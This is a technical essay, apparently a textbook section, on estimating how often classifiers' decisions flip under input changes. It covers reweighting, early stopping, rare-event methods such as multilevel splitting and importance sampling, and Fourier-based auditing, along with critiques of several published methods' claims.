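If the auditor's inputs come from a distribution Q instead of the input distribution D, reweighting can correct the average. Each record gets the weight

w(x) = D(x) / Q(x)

and the auditor averages w(x) times the record. Inputs that are five times as common in use as in the sample count five times. The weighted average is unbiased for the flip probability under D, provided that Q can produce every input that D can.

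Suppose 10% of the applications in a test set of 1,000 come from people with low incomes, but the share is 50% when the classifier is in use. Low-income applications then get a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 0.56. If changes flip the decision for 8% of the low-income applications and 1% of the others, the unweighted estimate is 1.7% and the weighted one is 4.5%.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 360 here. The actual loss of precision is greater, because the group with few applications also contains most of the flips. Half of the total weight falls on 100 low-income applications, and the estimate's standard error is 1.4 points, about the same as from 230 independent pairs drawn from D.

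Drawing 500 applications from each group would avoid most of this loss. Reweighting is for cases where the auditor has to use existing data. It can't help if a group is missing from the sample, and the weights are only as accurate as the auditor's knowledge of D. Auditors can also deliberately sample more heavily where they expect flips, then reweight to correct for it. Mangal and colleagues propose this technique, called importance sampling, for finding rare violations.

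### Stopping early

Choosing n in advance can waste queries when the first few dozen pairs already give a clear result. However, an ordinary 95% interval assumes a fixed n, so recomputing it every few pairs and stopping once the result is clear can reduce its coverage below 95%.

This invalidates the interval, whose guarantee holds only for a single look after a number of pairs fixed in advance. Each further look adds another chance of a false finding. If the true flip probability is exactly 5% and the auditor stops as soon as the interval excludes 5%, ten evenly spaced looks lead to a false finding about 19% of the time. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) discusses the same mistake in website experiments, where companies compare two versions of a page and check the results as visitors arrive. It reports that stopping at the first significant result more than doubles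 the rate of false findings by 10,000 observations. With no limit on the number of observations, a false finding is certain.

Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is also unsafe, because a Wald interval has zero width until the first flip is observed. If μ(h) is 5%, the first 30 pairs contain no flips 21% of the time, and an auditor who stopped there would report perfect robustness.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide δ equally among them. For ten looks with δ = 5%, the auditor uses a 99.5% interval each time. By Hoeffding's formula, the error bar after 18,445 pairs is then 0.013 instead of 0.010, a modest increase that gives the auditor nine chances to stop early.

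An auditor who wants to check the estimate after every pair needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) builds one by applying Hoeffding's inequality at every n, with shares of δ that sum to at most δ. If the share at n is δ/(n(n + 1)), for instance, the error bar after 18,445 pairs is 0.025, two and a half times the error bar for a sample size fixed in advance.

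Waudby-Smith and Ramdas obtain much narrower confidence sequences from a betting game. To test a candidate value v for the flip probability, the auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each pair before seeing it, at odds that are fair if v is correct. If v is correct, no strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance that the auditor's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The auditor rules out v if the wealth reaches 1/δ. The confidence sequence consists of the values not yet ruled out.

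Suppose v = 10% and δ = 5%, so the target is 20 units, and the auditor bets against flips so that each pair without a flip multiplies the money by 1.05 and each flip multiplies it by 0.55. These odds are fair if the flip probability is 10%, since 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. If no pair flips, the auditor reaches 20 units after 62 pairs, and each flip delays this by about 13 pairs. If the true flip probability is 1%, it takes roughly 70 pairs on average to rule out 10%. An auditor who staked everything on every pair would need only 29 pairs without a flip, as in the rule of three, but a single flip would leave nothing to bet.

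The same game works for any numbers between 0 and 1, so an auditor who applies several transformations to each input can bet on the share of flips per input. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) study surveys in which each respondent makes several choices, and they treat respondents, not choices, as the independent units. An auditor should likewise update the confidence sequence once per input, after applying all of that input's transformations.

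Molitor and colleagues distinguish stopping when a result is significant from stopping when the interval is narrow enough, and they also suggest requiring both. In an audit against a threshold, stopping at significance ends sampling sooner but may leave an imprecise estimate, such as 6% to 30%. They found that studies using common survey designs could often stop early, and that the average reduction in sample size often exceeded 25%. The reduction in a robustness audit could be larger or smaller, depending mainly on how far the flip probability is from the threshold.

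Early stopping also biases the estimate, even when the interval is valid. Suppose an auditor samples until the first flip and reports one divided by the number of pairs sampled as the estimate. If the true flip probability is 1%, the estimate averages 4.7%, because audits that end after a few pairs produce very high estimates. An auditor who stops early should therefore report the confidence sequence's interval and the stopping rule along with the estimate.

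## Estimating very small flip probabilities

A flip probability of one in a million would hardly matter to an insurer with 200,000 applications a year, which could expect one changed decision every five years. At the same flip probability, a camera system that classifies 30 frames per second would change a label about every nine hours. The camera's auditor may need to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, which is difficult with plain random sampling.

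For n independent pairs and a small flip probability p, the relative standard error (the standard error divided by p) is about

1/√(np)

Estimating a flip probability p with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 observed flips, which takes about 100/p pairs. That is 10,000 pairs for a flip probability of 1% and 100 million for one in a million.

Faster methods use information that labels don't contain, such as how close each transformed input came to flipping. They usually estimate the flip probability, p(x), for one input at a time.

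### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapt it to neural networks. They give each transformed input a margin, which is the highest score of any other label minus the score of the original label. The margin is negative while the label stays the same and reaches zero when it flips. The procedure for one input x is as follows:

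1. Draw N random transformations of x, such as 10,000, and compute the margin of each.
2. Set a threshold that the top 10% of the margins reach, and record the share that reaches it.
3. Discard the other transformations and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps. If the original draws were uniform, accept a step when the new transformation is allowed and still reaches the threshold, and otherwise stay put. Other distributions need an additional random test, so that likelier transformations remain likelier.
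5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

The moves in step 4 form a Markov chain, because each move depends only on the current position. After enough moves, the copies spread out over the transformations that reach the threshold. Without these moves, the later rounds would only count copies of the same few transformations.

Suppose the thresholds for a photograph turn out as follows.

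| Round | Threshold for the margin | Share that reaches it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.0 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | −6.4 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | −4.3 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | −2.6 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | −1.2 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Each share is easy to estimate because about 1,000 of the 10,000 samples reach the threshold. If the samples in every round were independent, the relative standard error would be 3% for each share and about 7% for their product. In practice, the copies remain somewhat similar to each other, so the error is larger.

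The moves take most of the queries. Webb and colleagues use up to 1,000 steps per copy on small problems, so the five rounds of moves in this example would take 50 million queries, half of what plain sampling needs for a 10% error. The advantage grows quickly as flips become rarer. For a flip probability of one in a trillion, splitting needs about 110 million queries, compared with 100 trillion for plain sampling.

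If no transformation flips the label, the threshold never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the product falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. A reported zero doesn't prove that no transformation flips the label, but any estimate above zero comes with examples of transformations that do.

### Splitting compared with formal verification

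Formal verification proves whether any input in a given range violates a stated property. Webb and colleagues compared verification with splitting, using a small network that takes six numbers and predicts whether two cars will collide. Verification had shown that 172 of 500 properties could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property found no violations for 8 of the 172.

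A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, and plain sampling took about 3 minutes. This comparison overstates splitting's speed advantage when violations are common, because plain sampling would then need far fewer than 10 billion draws.

On larger image networks, the splitting estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever flips were common enough to check. For a CIFAR-100 network with about 2 million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and plain sampling took about an hour. Images with more pixels needed more steps per copy. For rarer flips, the main evidence for the estimates is that repeated runs agreed closely and the results stabilized as the number of steps increased.

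Webb and colleagues also tracked an MNIST network during training designed to make it provably robust to changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel value. Robustness to changes of up to 0.2 improved, but robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data. The associated proof method ran out of memory at both larger sizes. Where both the proof method and the estimation method work, the share of images that no change can flip lies between their results, just as the worst-case flip rate lies between the results of proofs and searches.

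Splitting relies on the margin rising gradually towards a flip. Suppose the insurer's program wrongly denied only incomes within one cent of 30,490 euros, and the scores for neighbouring incomes were unaffected. The surviving samples would move away from the fault and towards the 30,000-euro cut-off, where the margin rises steadily. Repeating the run would probably give the same wrong estimate.

### Importance sampling

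In importance sampling, an auditor draws transformations from a distribution chosen to make rare flips common. The auditor then reweights the results, as they would for a test set that is unrepresentative of real use.

Suppose an image is 4.75σ from a flat boundary, so Gaussian noise flips its label about once in a million draws. If the auditor centres the noise on the nearest boundary point instead of on the image, half the draws flip the label, and each of these flips gets a very small weight. About 540 draws then give a relative standard error of 10%, compared with 100 million for plain sampling.

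Importance sampling works poorly with many input dimensions if the auditor only makes the noise stronger. Raising σ by 10% for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image makes the weights so uneven that the effective sample size falls by a factor of about 10²⁰. Shifting the centre of the noise avoids this problem because the weight then depends only on how far the draw moved in one direction. Webb and colleagues reject importance sampling because of its poor performance in many dimensions, but that objection does not apply to shifting the centre.

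The auditor therefore has to know where to centre the draws. In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) find these points by solving an optimisation problem that includes the whole model as constraints. The method finds the nearest failure, excludes everything beyond the flat plane through that point, and searches again in what remains. When no failures are left, the auditor draws from an equal mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each point found. The method works for random forests and common piecewise-linear neural networks. It requires white-box access to the model's weights or decision trees.

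### Missing a failure region

If failures occupy two separate regions and the auditor centres the draws on only one, the estimate can be badly wrong even though its confidence interval is narrow. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a ten-step random walk that fails if it strays too far up or down, with both kinds of failure equally likely. In the setting where failure was rarest, 10,000 draws centred on the upward failures gave an estimate of 9.4 in 100 million, with a 95% interval from 8.8 to 10.1. The true probability is about 19 in 100 million.

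The estimate is unbiased in theory because a draw that reached the other region would have an enormous weight. But each draw had less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it. More than 99% of such audits would contain no evidence of the missing half, and the error bar would not reflect it because it is computed from the same draws.

Bai and colleagues argue that the usual advice to find every failure region is too strict. As noise weakens, the nearest failures make up more of the total flip probability, so missing the others matters less. They tested this on one MNIST image and a small network with two layers of 20 neurons. Finding the first 100 centres took a week, but estimates using 1 to 41 centres were almost the same, and agreed with plain sampling where that was feasible.

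In that network, about 80% of the failures lay beyond the plane through the nearest point. The rest were close enough for the shifted noise to reach, and almost 1% of the draws landed on them. The random walk's two regions were too far apart for the shifted noise to reach both. Bai and colleagues accept that an estimate of the right order of magnitude can be enough for rare events, but an error of a factor of two could decide whether a classifier passes an audit against a threshold.

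A partial check is to increase the noise until plain sampling works, then compare the two methods. At the mildest setting of the random walk, the true probability was 6.4 in 10,000, but the draws centred on one region gave 3.2 in 10,000. A plain sample of 100,000 would reveal the error because it would contain about 64 failures instead of the 32 expected from that estimate. This check can still miss a region that matters only at lower noise.

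Error bars can be inaccurate even when every region is included. In a version of the random walk with upward failures only, Bai and colleagues found that, at one noise level, nominal 95% intervals built from all the centres contained the true value only 86% of the time.

### An upper bound from changes in the scores

*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) calculates an upper bound on p(x) for image transformations such as rotation, blur and changes in brightness. Unlike randomized smoothing, the method applies to the original classifier.

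Suppose a network gives its top label a probability of 0.9 and the second label 0.1. Half the difference, a, is 0.4. If a transformation changes every label's probability by less than 0.4, the top label stays on top. Let Z be the largest change in any label's probability under a random transformation. Then, for every positive number λ,

p(x) ≤ Pr[ Z ≥ a ] ≤ (average of e^(λZ)) / e^(λa)

The right-hand side is the Chernoff–Cramér bound. Since the true average is unknown, Pautov and colleagues estimate it from 200 random transformations and choose the λ that gives the lowest bound. They do this 30 times, take the highest result and divide it by 0.9 as a safety margin.

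The table shows results for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on 500 images. The second column gives the share of images that the network labels correctly at every setting on a grid. The last two columns give the shares that it labels correctly with a bound on p(x) below the stated value.

| Transformation | Correct on the whole grid | Bound below 1 in 10,000 | Bound below 1 in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
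| Rotation up to 10 degrees | 73.4% | 71.0% | 64.6% |
| Brightness up to 40% | 58.4% | 55.2% | 47.8% |
| Contrast up to 40% | 91.6% | 69.6% | 62.4% |
| Shift up to 20% of the width | 40.4% | 35.2% | 28.0% |

A bound of one in 10 billion from 6,000 draws is surprising, because the usual bound after 6,000 draws without a flip is about 0.05%. Pautov and colleagues explain that their method uses how much the probabilities change, not just whether the label flips. However, those changes are measured only for the sampled transformations.

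Suppose that a is 0.4 and no sampled Z exceeds 0.3. With λ = 300, the formula gives a bound of about 10⁻¹³. If one transformation in a million abruptly flipped the label, 6,000 draws would miss all of them 99.4% of the time. The formula would then give the same bound, although the true p(x) would be about 10 million times larger.

The proof excludes this case by assuming that the standard deviation of e^(λZ) is about as large as its mean. In the example, the standard deviation is about 1,000 times the mean, so the theorem no longer gives a useful guarantee. An auditor cannot verify the assumption from a sample that contains none of the rare transformations. The bound is therefore guaranteed only for classifiers already known to have no such jumps in their scores.

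Two of the published results also look suspicious. For combined changes in scale and brightness, the share of images certified is slightly higher than the share classified correctly at every grid setting (10.4% against 10.2% on CIFAR-10, and 13.4% against 13.0% on MNIST). If both figures cover the same images, at least one certified image in each dataset fails at a grid setting. Researchers still use the method. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026), for example, uses it and describes the result as a high-confidence guarantee.

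### Replacing sampling with a formula

With Gaussian noise and a flat boundary, p(x) depends only on the distance to the boundary, so an auditor who knows that distance doesn't need to sample. Han and colleagues estimate it from the network's scores and gradients. With two labels, let g(x) be the lead of the original label's score over the other. The distance is then approximately

g(x) / (length of the gradient of g at x)

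For example, if the lead is 4.75 and the gradient has length 10, the boundary is about 0.475 away. At σ = 0.1, p(x) is then about one in a million. With more than two labels, the formula for several boundaries is applied to these distances.

This version, called the Taylor estimator, uses only the slope at x, which may be misleading further away. The MMSE (minimum mean squared error) estimator averages the leads and gradients over several noisy copies of x. Han and colleagues found that five copies were enough.

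They timed the methods on 50 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18 network. Plain sampling with 10,000 noisy copies per image took almost 20 minutes on a graphics card. The MMSE estimator took 6 seconds and the Taylor estimator took 2, so they were about 200 and 600 times as fast. (The text of the paper gives speed-ups of only 17 and 35 times, which do not match its own runtimes.)

Both estimators closely matched plain sampling when the noise was weak but were less accurate when it was strong. The MMSE estimator was better, and it stayed accurate at higher noise levels for networks trained to have small gradients. The network's own confidence in its label was a poor substitute, partly because it doesn't depend on σ.

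These comparisons do not show that the formulas work for very rare flips. If p(x) is one in a million, 10,000 noisy copies will usually contain no flips. Han and colleagues also measured errors in 1 − p(x), which is almost the same whether p(x) is one in a million or one in 10,000.

Small errors in the distance matter much more for rare flips. If the true distance is 4.75σ, a distance estimate that is 10% too low makes the estimated flip probability about nine times too high, and one that is 10% too high makes it about twelve times too low. The formula therefore seems suitable for ranking images or estimating the order of magnitude of the probability, but not for a precise estimate. An auditor can improve the estimate by centring importance sampling on the boundary point the formula predicts and counting the actual flips there.

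### What each method requires

| Method | Access required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Labels | Unbiased estimate |
| Multilevel splitting | Scores | Estimate, with examples of flips |
| CC-Cert | Probabilities of all labels | Upper bound, if its assumption holds |
| Analytical estimators | Scores and gradients | Approximation for a nearly flat boundary |
| Importance sampling (Bai and colleagues) | The whole model | Estimate, if no important region is missing |

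An auditor who sees scores but not gradients can still estimate a gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, which takes 3,072 additional queries for a CIFAR-10 image. This fails if the service rounds its scores too coarsely. Rounding also hinders splitting, because there are no intermediate thresholds to use when the service returns "1.00" for almost every transformed image.

Importance sampling requires only labels once the auditor knows where to centre the draws. Finding every important region from labels alone is difficult, though, so an auditor with label-only access usually has to use plain sampling.

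Even with full access, a small average flip probability, μ(h), may be hard to estimate. Suppose one recording in a million always flips and the others never do, so μ(h) is one in a million. An auditor who calculated p(x) exactly for 10,000 random recordings would get zero for all of them 99% of the time. An auditor can use splitting to search over inputs as well as transformations if they have a mathematical description of the input distribution, as in the test with the two cars. A folder of old recordings provides neither such a description nor a way to move in small steps from one recording to another.

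## Estimating robustness from Fourier coefficients

Random sampling makes no use of how the classifier works. An auditor could instead write the classifier as a sum of simple functions, estimate how much each one contributes, and calculate the flip probability from those contributions. Ajarra and colleagues base their Active Fourier Auditor (AFA) on this idea and claim that it needs far fewer queries than random sampling. With a small correction, their formula for the flip probability is right for yes-or-no features that are independent and evenly split. It fails for other data, and no method can achieve the claimed reduction in queries for classifiers in general.

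### A classifier as a sum of products

Suppose every input consists of n yes-or-no features, with +1 for yes and −1 for no, and that the labels are also +1 and −1. For any set S of features, let χ_S(x) be the product of their values. It is +1 if an even number of the features in S are −1, and −1 otherwise. For the empty set it is always 1. Every function on such inputs is a weighted sum of these products, and *Random Max-CSPs Inherit Algorithmic Hardness from Spin Glasses* (2022) notes that there is only one way to write it:

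h(x) = Σ_S ĥ(S)·χ_S(x)

The weights ĥ(S) are the Fourier coefficients of h. A classifier that copies the first feature has a single coefficient of 1, for the set that contains only that feature. Parity of three features also has a single coefficient of 1, for the set of all three. (With this coding, parity is the product of the three values.) The majority of three features has four coefficients:

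h(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

For the input (+1, +1, −1), this gives ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, which is the majority label.

If all inputs are equally likely, ĥ(S) is the average of h(x)χ_S(x), so an auditor can estimate it by querying the classifier on random inputs. When labels are −1 and +1, ĥ(S) is the fraction of inputs on which the label equals χ_S(x), the product of the features in S, minus the fraction on which it differs. For example, the majority of three features agrees with the first feature on 75% of inputs and disagrees on 25%, so the coefficient is ½. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1.

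### From coefficients to the flip probability

Let the transformation turn an input x into a noisy copy y by flipping each feature independently with probability (1 − r)/2, where r is between 0 and 1. At r = 1, y equals x, and at r = 0, y is independent of x. The noise stability of the classifier h is the average of h(x)h(y). Voting theorists also study this quantity. Bun (2022), in *Influence and Stability*, asks how likely an election result is to survive random errors in recording the votes, and O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, connect noise stability with Arrow's theorem on voting systems.

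The noise stability follows from the coefficients in four steps:

1. Feature i keeps its value x_i with probability (1 + r)/2 and becomes −x_i with probability (1 − r)/2, so its average after the noise is r·x_i.
2. The features flip independently, so the average of χ_S(y) is r^|S|·χ_S(x), where |S| is the number of features in S.
3. The average of h(y) for a fixed x is therefore Σ_S r^|S|·ĥ(S)·χ_S(x).
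4. Multiply this by h(x) and average over all inputs. The product of χ_S and χ_T averages to zero for two different sets and is always 1 if the sets are the same, so only the squared coefficients remain.

noise stability = Σ_S r^|S|·ĥ(S)²

The flip probability is (1 − noise stability)/2. At r = 0.8, each feature flips with probability 10%. The stability of majority is then ¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.512 = 0.728, so its flip probability is 13.6%. Counting cases confirms this. Majority's output flips 2.8% of the time on the quarter of inputs with three equal features and 17.2% of the time on the rest, which averages 13.6%. The flip probability is 10% for copying one feature and 24.4% for parity.

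Coefficients on large sets make a classifier fragile, because r^|S| shrinks as the set S grows. At r = 0.8, the parity of 20 features has a stability of 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01, so its output flips 49% of the time. Majority is much more stable. According to Bun, its stability approaches (2/π)·arcsin r as the number of features grows. At r = 0.8 this limit is 0.59, which gives a flip probability of about 20%.

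### How the Active Fourier Auditor works

Twenty features have over a million possible sets. An auditor who estimated every coefficient and added up the squares would also add up a million small errors. AFA therefore looks for the large coefficients with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which dates from 1989:

1. Put all sets into one bucket. Its weight, the sum of the squared coefficients in it, is 1.
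2. Split the bucket into the sets that contain the first feature and the sets that do not.
3. Estimate the weight of each new bucket from queries, and discard those below a threshold.
4. Split the remaining buckets on the next feature, and continue until each bucket holds a single set.
5. Estimate the squared coefficient of each surviving set, multiply it by r^|S|, and add up the results.

For majority of three, the first split gives two buckets of weight ½ each, and the second gives four of weight ¼ each. The third split gives eight buckets containing one set each. Four of these sets have weight ¼. The empty set and the three pairs have weight zero, so the auditor discards them.

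The weights add up to 1, so at most 100 buckets can have a weight of 0.01 or more. With 20 features and that threshold, the auditor therefore estimates at most about 4,000 weights.

An auditor can estimate a bucket's weight without knowing the coefficients in it. For the bucket of sets that contain the first feature but not the second, the auditor draws many pairs of inputs. The two inputs in each pair agree from the third feature onwards but have independent random values for the first two features. For each pair, the auditor multiplies together the two labels and the two values of the first feature, which gives +1 or −1. The average of these products estimates the bucket's weight. The auditor must be able to choose the inputs, so a folder of old applications is not enough.

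Discarding light buckets can make the estimate very inaccurate. Ajarra and colleagues set ε = τ²/4, where ε is the error and τ is the threshold for a coefficient, so an error of 0.01 gives a threshold of 0.2. If a classifier takes the majority of 101 features, its largest coefficient is only about 0.08, so the algorithm would discard every set and report a stability of 0, which corresponds to a flip probability of 50%. The true stability is about 0.6 and the true flip probability is about 20%. Classifiers that add up many weak signals in this way are common.

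The auditor can at least detect the problem, because the squared coefficients must add up to 1. Suppose the surviving sets account for 0.7 of this total and the auditor has estimated the empty set's coefficient separately. The missing 0.3 then belongs to sets with at least one feature, so at r = 0.8 it adds between 0 and 0.24 to the stability. Reporting this range would be safer than reporting the sum alone.

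### The test on COMPAS

Ajarra and colleagues compared AFA with random sampling, using 1,000 samples for each method. They tested both on a logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted features, using the COMPAS data set about criminal defendants. The table shows each method's average error over ten runs, relative to a reference value that they computed from the whole data set.

| r | Chance that a feature flips | Error of random sampling | Error of AFA |
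|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| 0.30 | 35.0% | 0.333 | 0.078 |
| 0.35 | 32.5% | 0.299 | 0.139 |

They conclude that AFA is more accurate and that its advantage grows with r, but the advantage falls from 0.255 to 0.160 between the last two rows.

Chance cannot explain random sampling's average error of 0.333. Even if 1,000 samples means only 500 pairs, the standard error of the estimated flip probability is at most 0.022, and the average error is about 15 times that. The random-sampling estimate and the reference value must therefore measure different quantities.

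The appendix describes the baseline as the ordinary sampling estimator, which is unbiased for the flip probability. There are at least three places where a mismatch with the reference value could have arisen:

- The paper equates the flip probability with the noise stability. If the reference value was a stability and the baseline estimated a flip probability μ, the error would be close to |1 − 3μ|.
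- The text first gives r as the probability that a feature flips, and then gives (1 − r)/2. The baseline and the reference value may have used different versions.
- The main text has the baseline drawing from "the space of input features" and not from the data. If it gave equal weight to all combinations of features, it estimated the flip probability for a different population.

None of these explanations fits the numbers well. With evenly split, independent features, raising r from 0.25 to 0.30 changes the stability by at most 0.05 and the flip probability by at most 0.025. Under the first explanation, the error could then change by at most 0.075, but it rose by 0.30. Under the second, the maximum error falls from 0.125 at r = 0.25 to 0.05 at r = 0.30, whereas the observed error rose. The third could produce a large error, but such a small change in the noise probably wouldn't increase it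 tenfold. Real features are neither independent nor evenly split, so these limits may not hold exactly, but a mistake in the code or the reference values seems more likely.

AFA's error of 0.139 is also hard to explain if the reference value is right, so readers cannot tell from the table which method is better. The paper's table on differences in approval rates between groups raises similar doubts, because for two of its three models, random sampling and AFA each have exactly the same error on COMPAS as on a data set about students. A more convincing test would use a classifier whose flip probability is known exactly, such as majority of three.

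### Where the formula goes wrong

An auditor who mistakes noise stability for flip probability can easily fix the error by subtracting the formula's result from 1 and halving the difference.

A more serious problem arises when features are not evenly split between +1 and -1. Suppose a feature is +1 for 90% of applicants, so its average is 0.8, and the classifier copies it. At r = 0.8, the feature flips with probability 10%, so the label does too, and the true stability is 0.8.

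For such data, Ajarra and colleagues replace the products with functions that are uncorrelated under the actual input distribution. With a single feature, these are the constant 1 and the standardised feature (x − 0.8)/0.6. The classifier equals 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second, so the formula gives

0.8² + 0.8 × 0.6² = 0.928

This corresponds to a flip probability of 3.6%, little more than a third of the true value. The proof omits a term for the change in the feature's average, which flipping lowers from 0.8 to 0.64. That term is −0.128, exactly the difference between 0.928 and 0.8.

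The formula would be correct for a different kind of noise, in which each feature keeps its value with probability r and is otherwise redrawn from its own distribution. In the example, the auditor redraws the feature 20% of the time, and a redraw changes it with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, so the label changes 3.6% of the time. The two kinds of noise are the same for evenly split features, but for uneven ones they represent different errors. Flipping resembles a clerk who ticks the wrong box equally often for everyone, while redrawing changes a rare value 18% of the time and a common value only 2% of the time.

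Redrawing fixes the formula only if the features are independent. *Noise stability of functions with low influences* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz, 2008) studies functions of independent inputs with arbitrary distributions, but the columns of a real table are rarely independent. Suppose half of all applicants are retired and receive a pension, and the other half are not retired and receive none. A classifier approves everyone for whom the two columns agree. It approves all real applicants, so its only nonzero coefficient is 1, for the empty set, and the formula gives a stability of 1, meaning that noise never changes the decision. But if each column flips independently with probability 10%, the two disagree 18% of the time, so the decision changes 18% of the time. The noise produces combinations that never occur among real applicants, and coefficients computed from real applicants contain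 no information about how the classifier treats those combinations.

The formula also covers only one kind of transformation, the random flipping of yes-or-no features. An income first has to become such a feature, for example "at least 30,000 euros", and the noise then flips it as often for an applicant with 90,000 euros as for one with 30,010. The factor r^|S| comes from flipping yes-or-no values, so the result would not be the flip probability under changes of 20 euros, although Ajarra and colleagues say that their method extends to continuous features.

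The version that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025 has the same formula, claimed rate and COMPAS results as the 2024 preprint.

### The claimed number of queries

Ajarra and colleagues claim that AFA needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, while random sampling needs 1/ε². Reducing the error tenfold would then take ten times as many samples instead of a hundred times as many.

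The proof estimates a squared coefficient by dividing the samples into two groups, averaging h(x)χ_S(x) in each group, and multiplying the two averages. With 500 samples in each group, this is the same as averaging the 250,000 products of a value from one group and a value from the other. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality as if these products were independent, but each sample appears in 500 of them.

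The mistake is easiest to see when the first group has a single sample, so its average is +1 or −1. If the coefficient is ½, the estimate should be close to its square, ¼. As the second group grows, its average approaches ½, so the estimate approaches +½ or −½ instead. With 100,000 samples in the second group, the chance of an error above 0.2 is less than one in 10 trillion according to the proof, but the error is actually almost always above 0.2.

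With two equal groups, the estimate converges, but only at the usual rate. For a coefficient of ½, the standard error falls from 0.027 with 1,000 samples to 0.0027 with 100,000. The estimate converges faster only when the coefficient is very close to 0, 1 or −1.

The theorem can also give a negative sample size. Its formula includes the factor 1 − 4B, where B is the sum of r^|S| over all the discarded sets. For majority of three at r = 0.8, the discarded sets are the empty set and the three pairs, so B = 1 + 3 × 0.64 = 2.92 and the sample size is negative. More features usually make this worse, because the number of discarded sets grows exponentially.

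The proof also assumes the list of large coefficients is known and does not count the queries needed to find it. For an error of 0.01, the threshold for a bucket's weight is 0.04. To distinguish a bucket at the threshold from one at half that weight, the auditor has to estimate the weight to within 0.01, which takes about 74,000 pairs for a single bucket by Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence. Random sampling needs the same number of pairs to estimate the noise stability itself to within 0.01.

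No method achieves a rate of 1/ε for all classifiers, so no other proof of the claim could work. The argument is similar to the one for the general lower bound on estimating averages. Suppose we choose the labels of a classifier with 100 features at random for each input, with an average label of either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. For ε = 0.01, 75.5% of the labels are +1 in the first case and 74.5% in the second.

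At r = 0.8, the noise leaves all 100 features unchanged only 0.003% of the time. The labels of x and y are therefore almost always separate random draws, and the noise stability is almost exactly the square of the average label. The stability is 0.2601 in the first case and 0.2401 in the second, a difference of 2ε, so an estimate of it accurate to within slightly less than ε would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

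As with the general bound, choosing queries cleverly does not help. Telling the two cases apart at 95% confidence takes about 20,000 queries, and about 2 million for ε = 0.001.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2019), in *Approximating the noise sensitivity of a monotone Boolean function*, also use random functions to prove a limit. If an auditor accepts a fixed relative error, such as 10% of the flip probability, no method for general classifiers can improve on random sampling by more than a constant factor.

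### What the coefficients are good for

An auditor who knows the coefficients can calculate the flip probability at any noise level without further queries. The table gives these probabilities for evenly split, independent features.

| Classifier | Each feature flips 5% of the time | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one feature | 5.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| Majority of three | 7.1% | 13.6% | 29.7% |
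| Parity of three | 13.6% | 24.4% | 43.8% |
| Majority of very many | 14.4% | 20.5% | 33.3% |

Estimating robustness from Fourier coefficients takes modestly fewer queries than random sampling, because an auditor who samples at random can reuse the labels of the original inputs across noise levels. With random sampling, testing 1,000 inputs takes 2,000 queries at one noise level and 4,000 at three.

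The coefficients also measure how much each feature affects the label. Bun proves that the squared coefficients of all sets containing a feature add up to the probability that flipping this feature alone changes the label. For the majority function on three features, this sum is ¼ + ¼ = ½ for each feature. If the feature is a protected attribute, such as age, the sum measures individual fairness.

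With evenly split, independent features, the coefficient of the age feature alone equals the difference in approval rates between the two age groups. For example, a classifier that outputs the majority of three such features, one of which is age, approves 75% of one group and 25% of the other, so the coefficient is ½. Ajarra and colleagues give a more general equation for this difference, but its solutions for this classifier are 2 and −2, which is impossible because two approval rates cannot differ by more than 1.

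An auditor has to know something about the classifier to use substantially fewer queries than random sampling. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan study monotone classifiers, in which changing a feature from no to yes can never turn an approval into a denial. If the noise flips one of n features on average, their method needs about √n times fewer queries than random sampling, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The method repeatedly starts from a random input and switches features off one at a time, looking for a change of label. However, the constants are so large that, for a relative error of 10%, the prescribed number of switches is below one unless the classifier has billions of features.

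Small decision trees are a more practical case. Suppose a classifier has 20 features and reaches each decision after at most three yes-or-no questions. All its coefficients are then multiples of ¼, and those for sets of more than three features are zero. That leaves 1,351 coefficients to estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the labels of 1,395 random inputs are enough to estimate all of them to within ⅛ with 95% confidence. Rounding each estimate to the nearest multiple of ¼ then gives the exact coefficients, which determine the exact flip probability at every noise level.

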